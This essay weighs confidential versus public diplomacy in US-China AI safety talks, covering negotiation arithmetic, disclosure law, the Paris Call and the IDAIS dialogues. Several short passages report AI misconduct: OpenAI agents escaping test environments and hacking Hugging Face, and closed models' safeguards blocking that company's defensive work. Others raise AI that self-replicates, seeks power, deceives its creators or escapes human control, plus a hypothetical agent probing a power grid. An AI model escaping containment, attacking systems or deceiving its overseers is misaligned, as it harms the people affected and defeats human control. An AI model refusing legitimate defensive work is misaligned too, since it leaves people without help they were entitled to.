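Negotiators often describe the same contrast. Pruitt quotes Jan Egeland, a Norwegian official who helped arrange the secret Oslo talks between Israelis and Palestinians. Egeland said that the parties at the official talks then under way in Washington spent almost all their time blaming one another, while those in Norway spent at least 90 percent of their waking hours in "real negotiations".

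Egeland had a stake in Oslo's reputation, and secrecy was not the only difference between the two sets of talks. Israel had insisted on keeping the Palestine Liberation Organization out of the Washington talks, so the most important Palestinian representatives were absent. E-International Relations reports a similar claim by Henry Kissinger, who credited the secret channel he ran with advancing the Vietnam peace talks between 1970 and 1972. Better evidence is scarce, partly because theories of secret communication are harder to test than to propose, as Gill and Spirling point out.

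Privacy does not guarantee a serious discussion either. Reporters were not in the room for the official AI talks in Geneva in 2024, but the two delegations came to discuss different things and the talks achieved little.

### How the risk of exposure affects a decision

A little arithmetic shows why a negotiator might reject a good compromise for fear that it will become known. Suppose that a sound compromise is worth 4 to her, in whatever units she uses to measure success. If people at home learn what she conceded, she loses 6 in reputation. With a probability *p* of exposure, her expected gain is:

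4 − 6*p*

She accepts only if her expected result is above zero, which requires the chance of exposure, *p*, to be below two thirds. In a fully public negotiation *p* is 1, so her expected result is −2 and she refuses. If secrecy reduces *p* to one half, her expected result from the same compromise is 1 and she accepts.

A negotiator can accept a compromise if the chance of exposure is below the gain from the compromise divided by the loss from exposure. If the gain is 4, a negotiator who would lose 3 from exposure can accept the compromise in public, while one who would lose 12 needs the chance of exposure to be below one third. Confidentiality is therefore most useful where the home audience is most hostile to concessions.

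The same calculation supports a common objection, that participants who expect a leak will posture anyway. If each person who knows about the concession has an independent 10 percent chance of revealing it, the chance that at least one of ten people talks is about 65 percent, and the negotiator barely accepts. An eleventh person raises the chance to about 69 percent, and she refuses. A promise of confidentiality therefore changes her behaviour only if she believes the others will keep it.

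Experienced negotiators keep secret talks small, and some keep more than one channel open. Between 1990 and 1993, the British government communicated secretly with Martin McGuinness, a leader of the Irish republican party Sinn Féin. The channel had to close after a journalist exposed it. Pruitt reports that the peace process continued because other channels were still operating.

Publishing an agreement usually reveals at least some concessions. But by then the negotiator can also show what the other side gave up, which Pruitt says makes it easier to win support for the result at home. If this reduces her loss from 6 to 3, she comes out ahead by 1 even though her concessions are certain to be exposed. In that case she needs secrecy only until the agreement is complete.

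This calculation assumes that the compromise is sound. A negotiator who stood to gain 4 personally from a bad compromise would make the same calculation, so secrecy would make her just as willing to accept it.

### Backing down in private

Leaders may also want privacy when a dispute turns into a confrontation. Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, models a crisis in which each leader repeatedly chooses whether to attack, escalate or back down. A leader who backs down incurs an audience cost, which grows the longer the public confrontation lasts. Publicity helps by discouraging bluffs, so a leader who keeps escalating shows that the threat is serious, and the rival can decide to give way. But if both leaders escalate too far before they learn this, the audience cost becomes too high for either to back down.

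*Efficient Secrecy* (Kurizaki, 2007) presents a model in which a private threat of limited credibility can work as well as a fully credible public one, although Fearon's argument seems to favour public threats. A private threat is less credible because the leader who makes it can drop it with little consequence. But the leader who receives it also has a home audience, and a private threat is easier to obey because that leader can give in without public humiliation. Kurizaki illustrates the argument with the early twentieth-century dispute over the border between Alaska and Canada.

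The same could happen in a dispute over AI. Suppose American officials discover that an AI agent run by a Chinese company is probing the US power grid. If they privately threaten sanctions, Beijing can order the company to shut the agent down that night and never mention it. If the president makes the same threat on television, Beijing can't shut the agent down without appearing to give in.

The evidence for audience costs is weak, though. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for them in crises since 1945 and found "hardly any". Leaders usually made vague threats that left them room to retreat, and the public cared more about the policy than about whether leaders did what they had said they would. If that is right, leaders have less to gain from private threats than Kurizaki's argument implies.

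But Snyder and Borghard accept that a hawkish public may punish a leader for a weak policy, whether or not the leader had made a threat earlier. This is probably the greater danger for an American president who concedes something to China. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, give an example. They think access to the latest American models might help Chinese institutions defend themselves against cyberattacks, but would keep the subject off the agenda because it has become "politically radioactive" in the United States.

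### Are private promises worth anything?

If leaders can quietly drop private threats, they can break private promises the same way. In *An Assessment of Back Channel Diplomacy*, Wanis-St. John accepts that the freedom of back-channel talks comes with "little, if any, binding quality".

Robert Trager, a political scientist who has also written on the international governance of AI, argues that private statements can be credible. In *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, he points out that a threat on one subject may damage the whole relationship between two countries. A government that takes this risk reveals something about how much it cares about the subject, even if nobody else hears the threat. In *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy*, he cites the scholar Sartori's argument that governments protect their reputation for honest bargaining so that others will believe them later. Both arguments depend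 on governments dealing with each other again, as the United States and China will.

One experiment offers modest support for confidential talks. *Audience Costs and the Credibility of Public versus Private Threats* asked 1,203 US citizens to judge how likely countries were to stand firm in imaginary crises. Public and private threats both made a country seem more likely to stand firm, and public threats had a slightly larger effect. Chinese officials may judge American threats differently than American survey respondents would.

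Even an honest negotiator may be unable to keep a promise. Putnam calls this involuntary defection and cites the Japanese prime minister Eisaku Sato, who could not deliver on a promise he made to President Nixon about textile exports. Secrecy makes this more likely, because the people who must carry out the promise have had no chance to object.

MacCarthy and Schonander avoid much of the problem by asking for no promises. They want American and Chinese officials to share their methods for testing models and reducing risks, and to leave each country to adopt whatever it finds useful. They interpret the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons in this way, arguing that each government already wanted the policy for its own reasons and that the two sides negotiated only when and how to announce it. Breaking such an understanding would bring neither side much advantage. Their approach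 would not work for limits that a government would rather avoid, such as a cap on the capabilities of its own models. Private assurances would be a poor basis for such limits, particularly if secrecy also kept out the people most likely to notice a breach.

### Starting talks and keeping opponents out

Some talks never begin because one side demands a concession first. Wanis-St. John counts such demands among four uncertainties that back channels help leaders manage. The others are what opponents will do, what the rival really wants and whether the talks will succeed. A leader can explore all four in private without seeming to reward the rival or risking blame for a public failure.

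The Oslo talks show how confidentiality can keep negotiations going. In December 1992 Israel deported 415 activists of the Islamist group Hamas, and the Palestinian delegation left the official talks in Washington and did not return until April. The secret talks in Norway began in January and continued without interruption.

Guest and Williams note that US policymakers sometimes complain that their country has to make concessions just to get a dialogue with China. An unannounced or unofficial meeting could require fewer concessions, since neither government could present the other's attendance as a victory.

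Secrecy also gives opponents less time to organize. Scholars of peace talks call opponents "spoilers" if they want to stop an agreement or keep governments from carrying it out. In 1995 Israeli and Palestinian negotiators avoided them for nine months by moving between cities and hotels. When much larger delegations then met openly at a hotel near Haifa, crowds of Israeli settlers demonstrated outside and the negotiators moved to the Red Sea.

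Calling someone a "spoiler" implies that the agreement deserves to succeed. In AI talks, the label could apply to a member of Congress with sensible doubts about a deal, or to a company that knows a proposed safety test does not work. Secrecy also excludes people who are not trying to block an agreement. Corredor and Anderson (2024), in *Secrecy, Uncertainty, and Trust*, argue that back channels regularly shut women and their interests out of peace processes. *Measuring the Cost of Privacy*, a study of disputes at the World Trade Organization, says that governments are more likely to settle in private but can use the privacy to strike deals that harm other countries. An AI agreement between Washington and Beijing could similarly harm countries that took no part in the talks.

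Wanis-St. John found that secrecy helped Israelis and Palestinians reach early breakthroughs but became less useful over time and eventually counterproductive. He recommends beginning in secret, then relying on secrecy less and less while leaders build public support.

### What AI adds

A promise of confidentiality does not remove all the extra risks of talks on AI. Guest and Williams worry that participants could help a rival build more dangerous systems or reveal what their own country's systems can do. Some safety research could also help build more dangerous systems. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers, a common method, makes the model easier to control but also more useful, including to an army. AI companies may therefore worry about what employees who attend will reveal.

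Security flaws are even harder to discuss. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found unknown weaknesses in software. The company did not release the model publicly but let selected organizations use it to strengthen their defences. None of them was Chinese, and Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. If American officials learn of a flaw in software that both the United States and China use, publishing it before engineers can fix it would help attackers. Officials could warn their Chinese counterparts privately, but that would also tell a rival how to attack any American system that still had the flaw.

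Participants therefore need to limit what they tell each other, even in confidential talks. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment convenes Track 2 dialogues between American and Chinese experts. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), he suggests that the two sides discuss how to organize teams that try to make a model misbehave. He says they should not explain how they prompt models to disclose sensitive data, or share specialist knowledge in fields such as biology that could increase the danger. He wants the US government to ask AI developers which details would reveal company or national secrets, but to keep in mind that the companies have their own interests.

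Guest and Williams also recommend safer subjects, such as lessons from regulation and lines that no developer should cross. If participants follow this advice, disclosing much of what they say would do little harm to security, and their main remaining reason for confidentiality would be to protect themselves.

American participants could be accused of helping a rival. An AI company employee who tells Chinese scientists how to make a model safer may later have to explain to Congress why the advice did not also make the model more capable. Chinese participants, who have closer ties to the state, could face similar accusations at home. The Chatham House Rule would protect them from newspapers but probably not from their own government, which may expect a report when they return. Confidentiality may therefore help the Americans speak freely more than it helps the Chinese.

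Secrecy can also make exposure worse. When the press discovered the 2023 meetings in Geneva, the secrecy became part of the story. A report on an event at Tufts University warns that heavy reliance on secrecy invites strategic leaks, true or false, and that mediators who cannot explain what is holding up the talks get blamed for the lack of progress. In the earlier calculation, secrecy makes exposure less likely but may increase the loss. If the negotiator loses 10 instead of 6 when a hidden meeting is discovered, she needs the chance of exposure to be below 40 percent.

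Organizers can reduce this risk by announcing that a meeting exists and keeping only the discussion private, as Brookings and Tsinghua do.

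## The case for public accountability

Outsiders who know only that a meeting exists can't tell what the participants agreed or whose interests they served. The argument for disclosing more has three premises. First, people who bear a risk are entitled to know what others agree about it. Second, negotiators may put their own interests, or those of their employer or a foreign host, ahead of the interests of the people at risk. Third, outsiders can discover this only if someone discloses what the negotiators did.

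### A right to know

The argument for a right to know is strongest for risks that people cannot avoid. A bank's customers cannot opt out of an AI agent's attack on the bank the way a patient can refuse a new drug. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, discussed such an attack at an AI safety summit that her country and the UN held in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. According to allAfrica (2026), she agreed that an AI company should have to pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank, and added that small states often have no say in the rules that affect them. The United States and China could decide which AI incidents deserve a warning, and who receives one, without telling Barbados.

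Immanuel Kant proposed a test for such cases in *Perpetual Peace* (1795), now known as the publicity principle. An action that affects other people's rights is unjust if the person acting could not openly state the principle behind it without defeating its purpose. One of Kant's examples is a large state that plans to absorb a smaller one whose territory is in its way. The plan fails the test because small states would band together against the large state if it announced this policy.

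One test of an agreement is whether the governments could announce it without defeating its purpose. A promise to warn each other of AI accidents passes easily, since both governments announced it. An agreement to share the software flaws their models find, and to exploit them in other countries until someone fixes them, would fail because announcing it would prompt everyone else to look for the flaws.

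Kant's test allows closed meetings, because announcing a policy of negotiating in private and publishing any agreement does not defeat that policy. Kant also warned that a policy can pass the test and still be unjust, because a state strong enough to overcome all resistance has no need to hide its plans. The two leading AI powers, for example, could publish a deal in full and still impose it on everyone else.

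Governments took up the idea after the First World War. The Bolsheviks had embarrassed Russia's allies in 1917 by publishing the tsarist government's secret treaties. In January 1918 President Woodrow Wilson made "open covenants of peace, openly arrived at" the first of his Fourteen Points, though he soon explained that he objected to secret agreements, not private discussion. Under the Covenant of the League of Nations, no new treaty was binding until its parties had registered it.

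Article 102 of the UN Charter requires members to register every treaty and international agreement with the UN Secretariat, which publishes it. This duty is weak because an unregistered agreement still binds its parties, who only lose the right to invoke it before a UN body such as the International Court of Justice. The requirement also covers only legally binding agreements, and the American and Chinese commitments of September 2026 appear to be political promises.

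An oral understanding can be binding in principle. In 1933 an international court held Norway to an assurance about Greenland that its foreign minister had given a Danish diplomat in conversation. But governments register an agreement by submitting its text, so if Trump and Xi did reach an understanding on military AI in Shenzhen, they would have to write it down before anyone could register it.

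### Whose interests negotiators serve

Negotiators can serve someone other than the public without being corrupt. An official who wants something to announce at the end of a summit may settle for an empty promise. A company employee may recommend safety tests that her firm already runs but smaller competitors cannot afford. In September, the big American companies asked the UN for testing and verification that, Roytburg notes, would be easiest for a few well-funded firms. A scholar who relies on a Chinese host for invitations may avoid awkward subjects.

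Governments may also have different priorities from the people they represent. The UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July 2026, followed six months of consultations that drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Brookings reports that governments were the only group to rank building countries' AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. People who send submissions to the UN are not a representative sample of the public, but the difference is a reason not to assume that officials meeting in private will weigh the risks as outsiders would.

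Participants in Track 2 talks may have their own bias. For an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk, Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat, asked two small groups to rate twelve possible topics for an official US-China dialogue on AI safety. Seven former officials who had taken part in talks with China thought only two topics had a better than even chance of meaningful progress. Six people from Track 2 and AI safety work were more optimistic about nearly every topic. They may know the subject better or have come to believe in the talks they attend. Kimmel found the participants through professional contacts and referrals, so the results are weak evidence, but a reader of a joint Track 2 paper would want to know that its authors may be unusually hopeful.

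Only disclosure can expose an unfaithful negotiator, but the disclosure does not have to be public. A legislative committee that reads secret documents can also catch a bad deal, so this argument supports telling someone independent who has the power to object. The case for telling the public is stronger when the overseers share the negotiators' interests, or when the people at risk live in another country.

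### How much trust secrecy requires

The earlier calculation considered what a negotiator gains from a deal. The public's position is different, because it does not know what kind of negotiator it has. Suppose that a faithful negotiator brings the public a gain of 4, an unfaithful one brings a loss of 10, and having no deal is worth 0. If *q* is the chance that the negotiator is unfaithful, the public's expected result from a secret negotiation is:

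4(1 − *q*) − 10*q* = 4 − 14*q*

This is positive only if *q* is below 4/14, or about 29 percent. By allowing secrecy, the public gains 1.2 on average if one negotiator in five is unfaithful, but loses 1.6 if two in five are. The calculation assumes that a faithful negotiator could not reach the same deal in public; if she could, secrecy would only add risk.

The answer changes a great deal with the assumptions:

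| Assumption | Public's expected result from secrecy | Highest acceptable chance of an unfaithful negotiator |
|---|---|---|
| A bad deal costs 10 | 4 − 14*q* | 29% |
| A bad deal costs 100 | 4 − 104*q* | 4% |
| A bad deal costs 10, but independent overseers stop half of all bad deals | 4 − 9*q* | 44% |
| A bad deal costs 10, and having no deal costs 3 | 4 − 14*q*, compared with −3 | 50% |

Much of the disagreement about AI talks is about whether a bad agreement or no agreement is more dangerous. People who fear that a bad agreement could let a dangerous system loose will tolerate very little doubt about the negotiators, while people who think the world is already in danger without an agreement will tolerate much more.

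Nobody knows *q*. The public would normally estimate it from negotiators' past behavior, which secrecy conceals. Secrecy may also raise *q*, because a person who hopes to profit from a bad deal has more reason to become a negotiator when the terms will stay secret.

### Companies in the room

Some critics object to companies helping to write the rules for their own products. In October 2023 more than 100 organizations and individuals, including Britain's Trades Union Congress, wrote to Prime Minister Rishi Sunak about his AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. They complained that it was a closed event that gave a few companies too much influence and the workers and communities most affected by AI too little. Bletchley was an official summit, but the complaint applies at least as well to an unofficial meeting with an unpublished guest list.

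Executives have since gained more access, including at the G7 summit in Évian. The AI for Good Global Commission, a new body of about 44 members that brings executives together with heads of state, first met in July 2026. On 24 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council that these companies must be accountable too. "Power on this scale cannot go unaccountable," he said, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

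Keeping companies out would deprive the talks of some technical expertise. Xu and Sun (2024), in *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue*, found that Track 2 talks on AI had mostly drawn foreign policy and military professionals. They wanted more scientists and industry experts because a group without them may neglect the technical side of safety. The concerns about company influence and missing expertise are both reasonable, and participants could address them by disclosing who employs them and letting outsiders comment on their proposals.

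Governments already know how to ask for public comment. Kimmel points out that after the Beijing summit of May 2026, the US government invited comments on the planned Board of Trade, including on tariffs for non-sensitive goods. Kimmel wants it to do the same for the AI dialogue before negotiators settle the agenda. This would place little burden on the negotiators, since they would not have to reveal their own positions.

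### Fears of Chinese influence

Security critics worry that China uses unofficial meetings to influence Americans or learn from them. Alex Joske, an Australian researcher, argues in *Spies and Lies* (2022) that China's Ministry of State Security used front organizations, including a think tank called the China Reform Forum, to cultivate foreign scholars and officials and convince them that China's rise would be peaceful. His cases predate the current AI dialogues and are not evidence that any of those dialogues serves the same purpose, but they give American participants good reason to ask who is behind a Chinese host.

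Other sceptics think official talks themselves help Beijing. Kimmel describes a camp in Washington that believes China has an incentive to concede very little and prolong talks while the status quo suits it. Its members point to China's poor record on earlier cyber and trade commitments and to "distillation", in which developers train a model on the outputs of a rival's model. Kimmel calls these "fair points" but replies that some risks, such as terrorists using AI to build weapons, threaten both countries.

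Security critics and democratic critics both want more oversight, but they want to inform different people. Publishing the names, hosts and funders of a dialogue would help both. Publishing the full discussion would help citizens judge the participants, but it would also give Chinese laboratories any technical detail that an American accidentally revealed. Critics who mainly fear leaks should prefer that participants report to their own government, as the American group that went to Thailand in 2024 did.

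### Countries outside the deal

At a Security Council session on 23 September 2026, the day Xi's state visit to Washington began, Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, said that because everyone would bear the risks of uncontrolled AI, decisions about them "cannot rest with a handful of companies or capitals". Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026) reports that he also warned that efforts to pace the most advanced AI could become "a new form of gatekeeping". If a few countries set the pace and used restrictions to hold the others back, a safety agenda could become a way to exclude them from the technology.

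Pakistan is a founding member of China's new organization for AI cooperation, and Roytburg reads a similar line in the speech as a criticism of American controls on chip exports. Dar's interest in those controls does not make his point about decisions wrong, and the point applies to Beijing too. Others made the same point without mentioning chips. *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026), a Reuters report published by Dunya News, quotes Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, who told the session that developing countries should not simply receive standards they had too little part in creating.

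So far, these countries have little reason to object to the US-China incident channel, because it imposes no duties on them and they would benefit if it prevented a war. They would have a much stronger reason if Washington and Beijing agreed which models other countries may buy, or kept quiet about a flaw in widely used software. Unless the two governments publish their agreements, other countries cannot tell whether those agreements are harmful.

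### What US law would disclose

Congress passed the Case-Zablocki Act in 1972, after senators discovered that presidents had made secret military commitments abroad. The Act requires the executive branch to send Congress the international agreements it makes without a Senate vote. Since September 2023, an amendment has extended this duty to non-binding documents that could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact on US foreign policy, or that the chair or senior minority member of a foreign affairs committee requests in writing. The State Department must report to Congress every month and publish most of the texts within 120 days of their taking effect.

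The September promise of an incident channel arguably qualifies, because it is in writing and matters to foreign policy. The Shenzhen understanding is a harder case. Officials must write down an oral agreement that is meant to bind the country, but the amendment refers to non-binding "instruments", a word that normally means documents. Government lawyers could therefore call the understanding a conversation and not report it.

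The amendment also exempts non-binding instruments made under the authority of the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies. The two armed forces promised in September to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication. If that memorandum covers AI and is not legally binding, the Act may not require anyone to report it.

The Logan Act of 1799 makes it a crime for Americans to deal with a foreign government without authority in order to influence its conduct in a dispute with the United States, or to defeat American measures. It does not require disclosure. Prosecutors have brought only two indictments under it and have won no convictions. Its main effect on Track 2 talks is probably to give opponents something to accuse participants of, which may make participants more secretive.

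The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 comes closer to what democratic critics want. It requires advisory committees to have a balanced membership, announce their meetings, make their records available and usually admit the public. But the Act covers only groups that the government sets up or "utilizes" for advice. In 1989 the Supreme Court read that word narrowly, excluding a bar association committee that the Justice Department regularly consulted about judicial candidates. A think tank that runs its own dialogue and briefs officials afterwards almost certainly falls outside the Act.

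| Law | An oral understanding between leaders | A Track 2 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Case-Zablocki Act | Covered if meant to be legally binding, probably not otherwise | Not covered, because the authors do not act for the government |
| Logan Act | Not covered, because the president has authority to negotiate | Conceivably covered, but the Act requires no disclosure |
| Federal Advisory Committee Act | Not covered, because the leaders are not an advisory committee | Covered only if the government set up or controlled the group that wrote it |

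American law therefore requires the least disclosure where the public record of the AI talks is least complete. Congress could close part of this gap by requiring officials to write down and report any significant understanding between leaders, even one not meant to be binding. A president might avoid the requirement by describing more understandings as exchanges of views.

### Who oversees the Chinese side

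Chinese negotiators also face oversight, but it comes from their superiors. The constitution gives the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, the power to ratify treaties and important agreements, and a 1990 law requires it to publish those it ratifies. Political understandings like those of 2026 do not need ratification. The Communist Party controls the legislature, and Xi leads the party commission that directs foreign policy, so the officials who review a deal he makes with Trump answer to him.

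The Chinese government also closely monitors unofficial talks. Under a law in force since 2017, a foreign organization without a registered office in China needs a Chinese partner and an official filing before it can hold a temporary event there, and the police supervise such activities. China's secrecy law covers diplomatic matters, so a Chinese participant who speaks too freely about a meeting could face legal penalties. The state can know a great deal about a dialogue in Beijing without the Chinese public knowing anything about it.

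The purpose of American disclosure is to let Americans judge their own officials, and they can do that whatever China does. Some Americans may conclude that disclosure would be one-sided, and it would be, since Washington would explain its actions while Beijing would not. But Americans can also learn about the talks from Chinese sources. In May 2026, they learned of the AI dialogue partly from a Chinese spokesman.

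### Do open forums work better?

Critics of closed talks often want governments to use open forums instead, and several such forums met in the autumn of 2026. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), France convened the Security Council session of 23 September, the Council's first on safety risks from increasingly capable AI. The AI scientist Yoshua Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked for common standards. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports that Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, replied that the companies were saying the world could not leave the prevention of disaster to them, and that "they are right".

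The session also let a victim of an AI incident speak publicly. In July, AI agents built by OpenAI had escaped from their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told the Council that when his team tried to use closed American models to defend itself, the models' safeguards blocked the work. The team used an open Chinese model instead. Delangue has a commercial interest in open models, but any country deciding which systems to rely on in an emergency would want to hear his account. If he had told only American and Chinese officials, most countries would not have heard it.

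The open session did not bring the United States any closer to shared rules. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected any "new global governance structure". That same week his government agreed privately with China on an incident channel. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of private talks, because two countries can agree on an incident channel much more easily than all countries can agree on rules. Even at the open session, Altman asked for secure channels in which governments and technical experts could share newly found weaknesses, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

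The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November went further because companies signed it alongside governments. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) contains the full text. The signatories promise to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format and add them to a shared public collection. Policymakers also promise confidential channels for whistleblowers.

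Published accounts differ on who signed the Paris Call. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports six countries and ten companies. The Dutch government's list has nine of each, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and omitting the Japanese company Sakana AI. Two weeks later President Macron spoke of 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. China, Google and Meta had not signed when Stanciuc wrote, and neither had the United States, although Scott Bessent took part in the discussion. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks teeth.

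At the Bridgetown summit on 23 November, Guterres made the most ambitious proposal, calling on governments to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risk, with common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent oversight. He also asked for more openness about serious incidents and near misses so countries could learn from one another, as Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports.

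A UN framework would answer the complaint of countries like Barbados and Pakistan. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the July dialogue had never taken part in any discussion of AI. But he leaves office at the end of December 2026, and the Global Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027. Some experts who assessed the July session found it abstract. Even if it includes every country, an open forum cannot make the United States and China accept limits they do not want.

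### Are public texts vague because they are public?

Defenders of secrecy can point to the Paris Call as evidence that publicity produces empty language. Developers promise to support outside testing only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices". The signatories recognize only the value of "exploring whether" a mechanism for sharing information about incidents would help. Negotiators who expect critics to examine every word may well avoid making commitments.

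But the same document contains a much firmer promise, in which developers commit to mechanisms that can shut down the models they control, including during training and internal use. The whole text is public, so publicity can't explain why this promise is firm and the one on outside testing is hedged. The companies were probably more willing to build a shutdown switch, which they would control, than to let outsiders test their models.

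Public rules can also be precise. California's 2025 law on advanced AI defines a "critical safety incident" and generally gives developers 15 days to report one. American and Chinese officials worked out their incident channel in private, and neither government's text defines an incident. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) calls the one-page Chinese statement "light on details". A more exact private version may exist, but the public has no way to know.

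Publishing a vague promise at least lets outsiders find its weak point. In 2015 Xi and President Obama announced that neither government would knowingly support the theft of trade secrets by hacking "with the intent of" helping its own companies compete. Kimmel calls the pledge short-lived and unenforceable, because neither side trusted the other to judge intent. Publishing the pledge did not make it last, but anyone could read the clause and see the problem. The Shenzhen understanding may have a similar flaw, and publishing its terms would show which of Bessent's three versions, if any, the two presidents accepted.

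## The case for closed discussion and published results

Outsiders can find a weak clause in a published agreement without knowing who proposed it. Participants could therefore keep their conversation private but publish the fact that they are meeting, the agenda, the funders and the results. An AI company employee could then describe a failed safety test without being named in the press, and the public could still judge what was published.

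### Keeping secrets openly

Citizens cannot hold officials to account for a policy they know nothing about, but they would want some policies that work only if officials keep them secret. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) gives the example of a police operation against a local mafia. If the police announce the date, the suspects will hide.

The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1999), in *Democratic Secrecy*, argued that officials can keep secrets democratically if they decide openly to have them. For example, a legislature can publicly debate whether the police may plan surprise raids, and under what conditions, without learning the date of any raid. Dorota Mokrosinska's *People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* identifies two conditions in Thompson's defense of secrecy, that it be necessary and that there be "second order publicity about first order secrecy".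 Thompson also wanted officials to limit how much they hide and for how long.

Thompson's argument rules out second-order secrecy, which is secrecy about the fact that something is being kept secret. The 2023 Geneva meetings were kept from the public in this way, whereas Brookings and Tsinghua acknowledge their dialogue. People who know that a dialogue exists can ask who pays for it or press a congressional committee to question the participants. The nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick, by contrast, thought that secrecy can sometimes make an action right, and that people who believe this should keep fairly quiet about it. A public that accepted Sidgwick's advice could never object to a particular secret, because it would not know that the secret existed.

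Confirming that a secret exists can give it away. If American officials confirmed that they had discussed a flaw in a particular operating system with China, attackers would know where to look. US agencies can answer some requests for documents by refusing to confirm or deny that the documents exist, which lawyers call a Glomar response. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes such refusals as compatible with publicity if the public has debated the permitted grounds for refusing and someone checks how officials use them.

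Officials could satisfy Thompson's condition too easily, with a very general rule. Few voters would object to "diplomats may talk in private", but they might still object to a secret deal on military AI. A useful rule for AI talks would specify which subjects officials may keep confidential, who checks their decisions and when the secrecy ends. The time limit would have to be short, because a record released after ten years may interest historians, but the AI models it concerns will be long out of use.

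### Good reasoning and public answers

Simone Chambers, another political theorist, argued in *Behind Closed Doors* (2004) that people who deliberate should test their reasons against criticism and give reasons that the wider public could accept. Privacy helps with the testing, since participants can admit doubt or change their minds without an audience. But it also lets them rely on reasons that appeal only to the people in the room. In public debate, speakers may flatter the audience instead of answering the argument.

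Suppose safety staff from American and Chinese AI companies meet privately to discuss outside audits. They may examine the costs and technical problems more honestly than they would in public, and conclude that audits are not worth the trouble. But everyone present works for a company that would be audited, so nobody has had to explain the conclusion to a hospital that relies on those companies' systems. Publishing the reasons along with the conclusion would remedy this by letting the hospital respond.

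The philosopher Brian Kogelmann argues in *Secret Government* that even legislators should deliberate behind closed doors, provided that outside mechanisms hold them to account and that they are chosen by a careful method. Unofficial AI dialogues often have neither safeguard.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are the best-known attempt to combine closed discussion with published results. Four scientists convened the first meeting in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. They were Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu now at Tsinghua. According to *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023), the research organization FAR.AI ran the event with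 a Berkeley research center and the Ditchley Foundation. Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, who helped develop the event, later founded the Safe AI Forum. According to *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*, the Forum began as a FAR.AI project, became independent in late 2024 and now hosts the series.

The group has met five times. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists the signatories of the first four statements. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026) contains the full text of the fifth statement in Chinese and English.

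| Meeting | What the signatories asked for | Signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Coordinated global action on AI safety research and governance | 19 |
| Beijing, March 2024 | A ban on developing AI that can replicate or improve itself autonomously, seek power, deceive its creators, or help people build weapons of mass destruction or conduct cyberattacks | 24 |
| Venice, September 2024 | International emergency preparedness, stronger safety guarantees from developers, and research on verification | 31 |
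| Shanghai, July 2025 | Mandatory safety evaluations, global red lines that others can verify, and systems designed to be safe from the start | 32 |
| London, April 2026 | Joint work by governments against AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse | Bengio, Yao, Russell, Zhang and others |

The scientists usually agree on a text before they talk to people in power. In Beijing they spent the first day on technical and policy discussions, which ended in the statement on red lines, and presented it to senior Chinese officials and chief executives on the second day. In Venice they also drafted first. Policy experts, including former heads of state, joined for the second half, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). This order makes it harder for a government to shape the text.

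Not everyone who signed the statements is an independent scientist. An official of the OECD, an intergovernmental organization, signed in Oxford. A senior official of Singapore's media and technology regulator signed in Venice, as did Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland. Two staff members of a research institute under China's industry ministry signed in Shanghai. Readers can take these connections into account because the organizers publish most signatories' positions alongside their names.

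The organizers disclose less about the meetings with officials. They do not name the senior Chinese officials whom the scientists met in Beijing and Shanghai, and all they say about the Beijing group is that it "expressed enthusiasm" about the statement. The scientists use these meetings to try to influence policy, so the public has more reason to know the officials' names than to know which computer scientist raised which technical point.

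Publication reaches ordinary readers in China, which a confidential report to governments would not. Huanqiu, a Chinese news site, covered the Shanghai meeting in *“AI教父”辛顿, 姚期智等科学家* (2025). It told readers that AI systems might escape human control and explained how the new statement differed from the one agreed in Beijing.

### Did anything follow?

Zhang said at the time of the Venice meeting that many governments, including China's, had used the statements as a source when writing policies and regulations. He may well know, but he helped found the series and did not name any of the policies.

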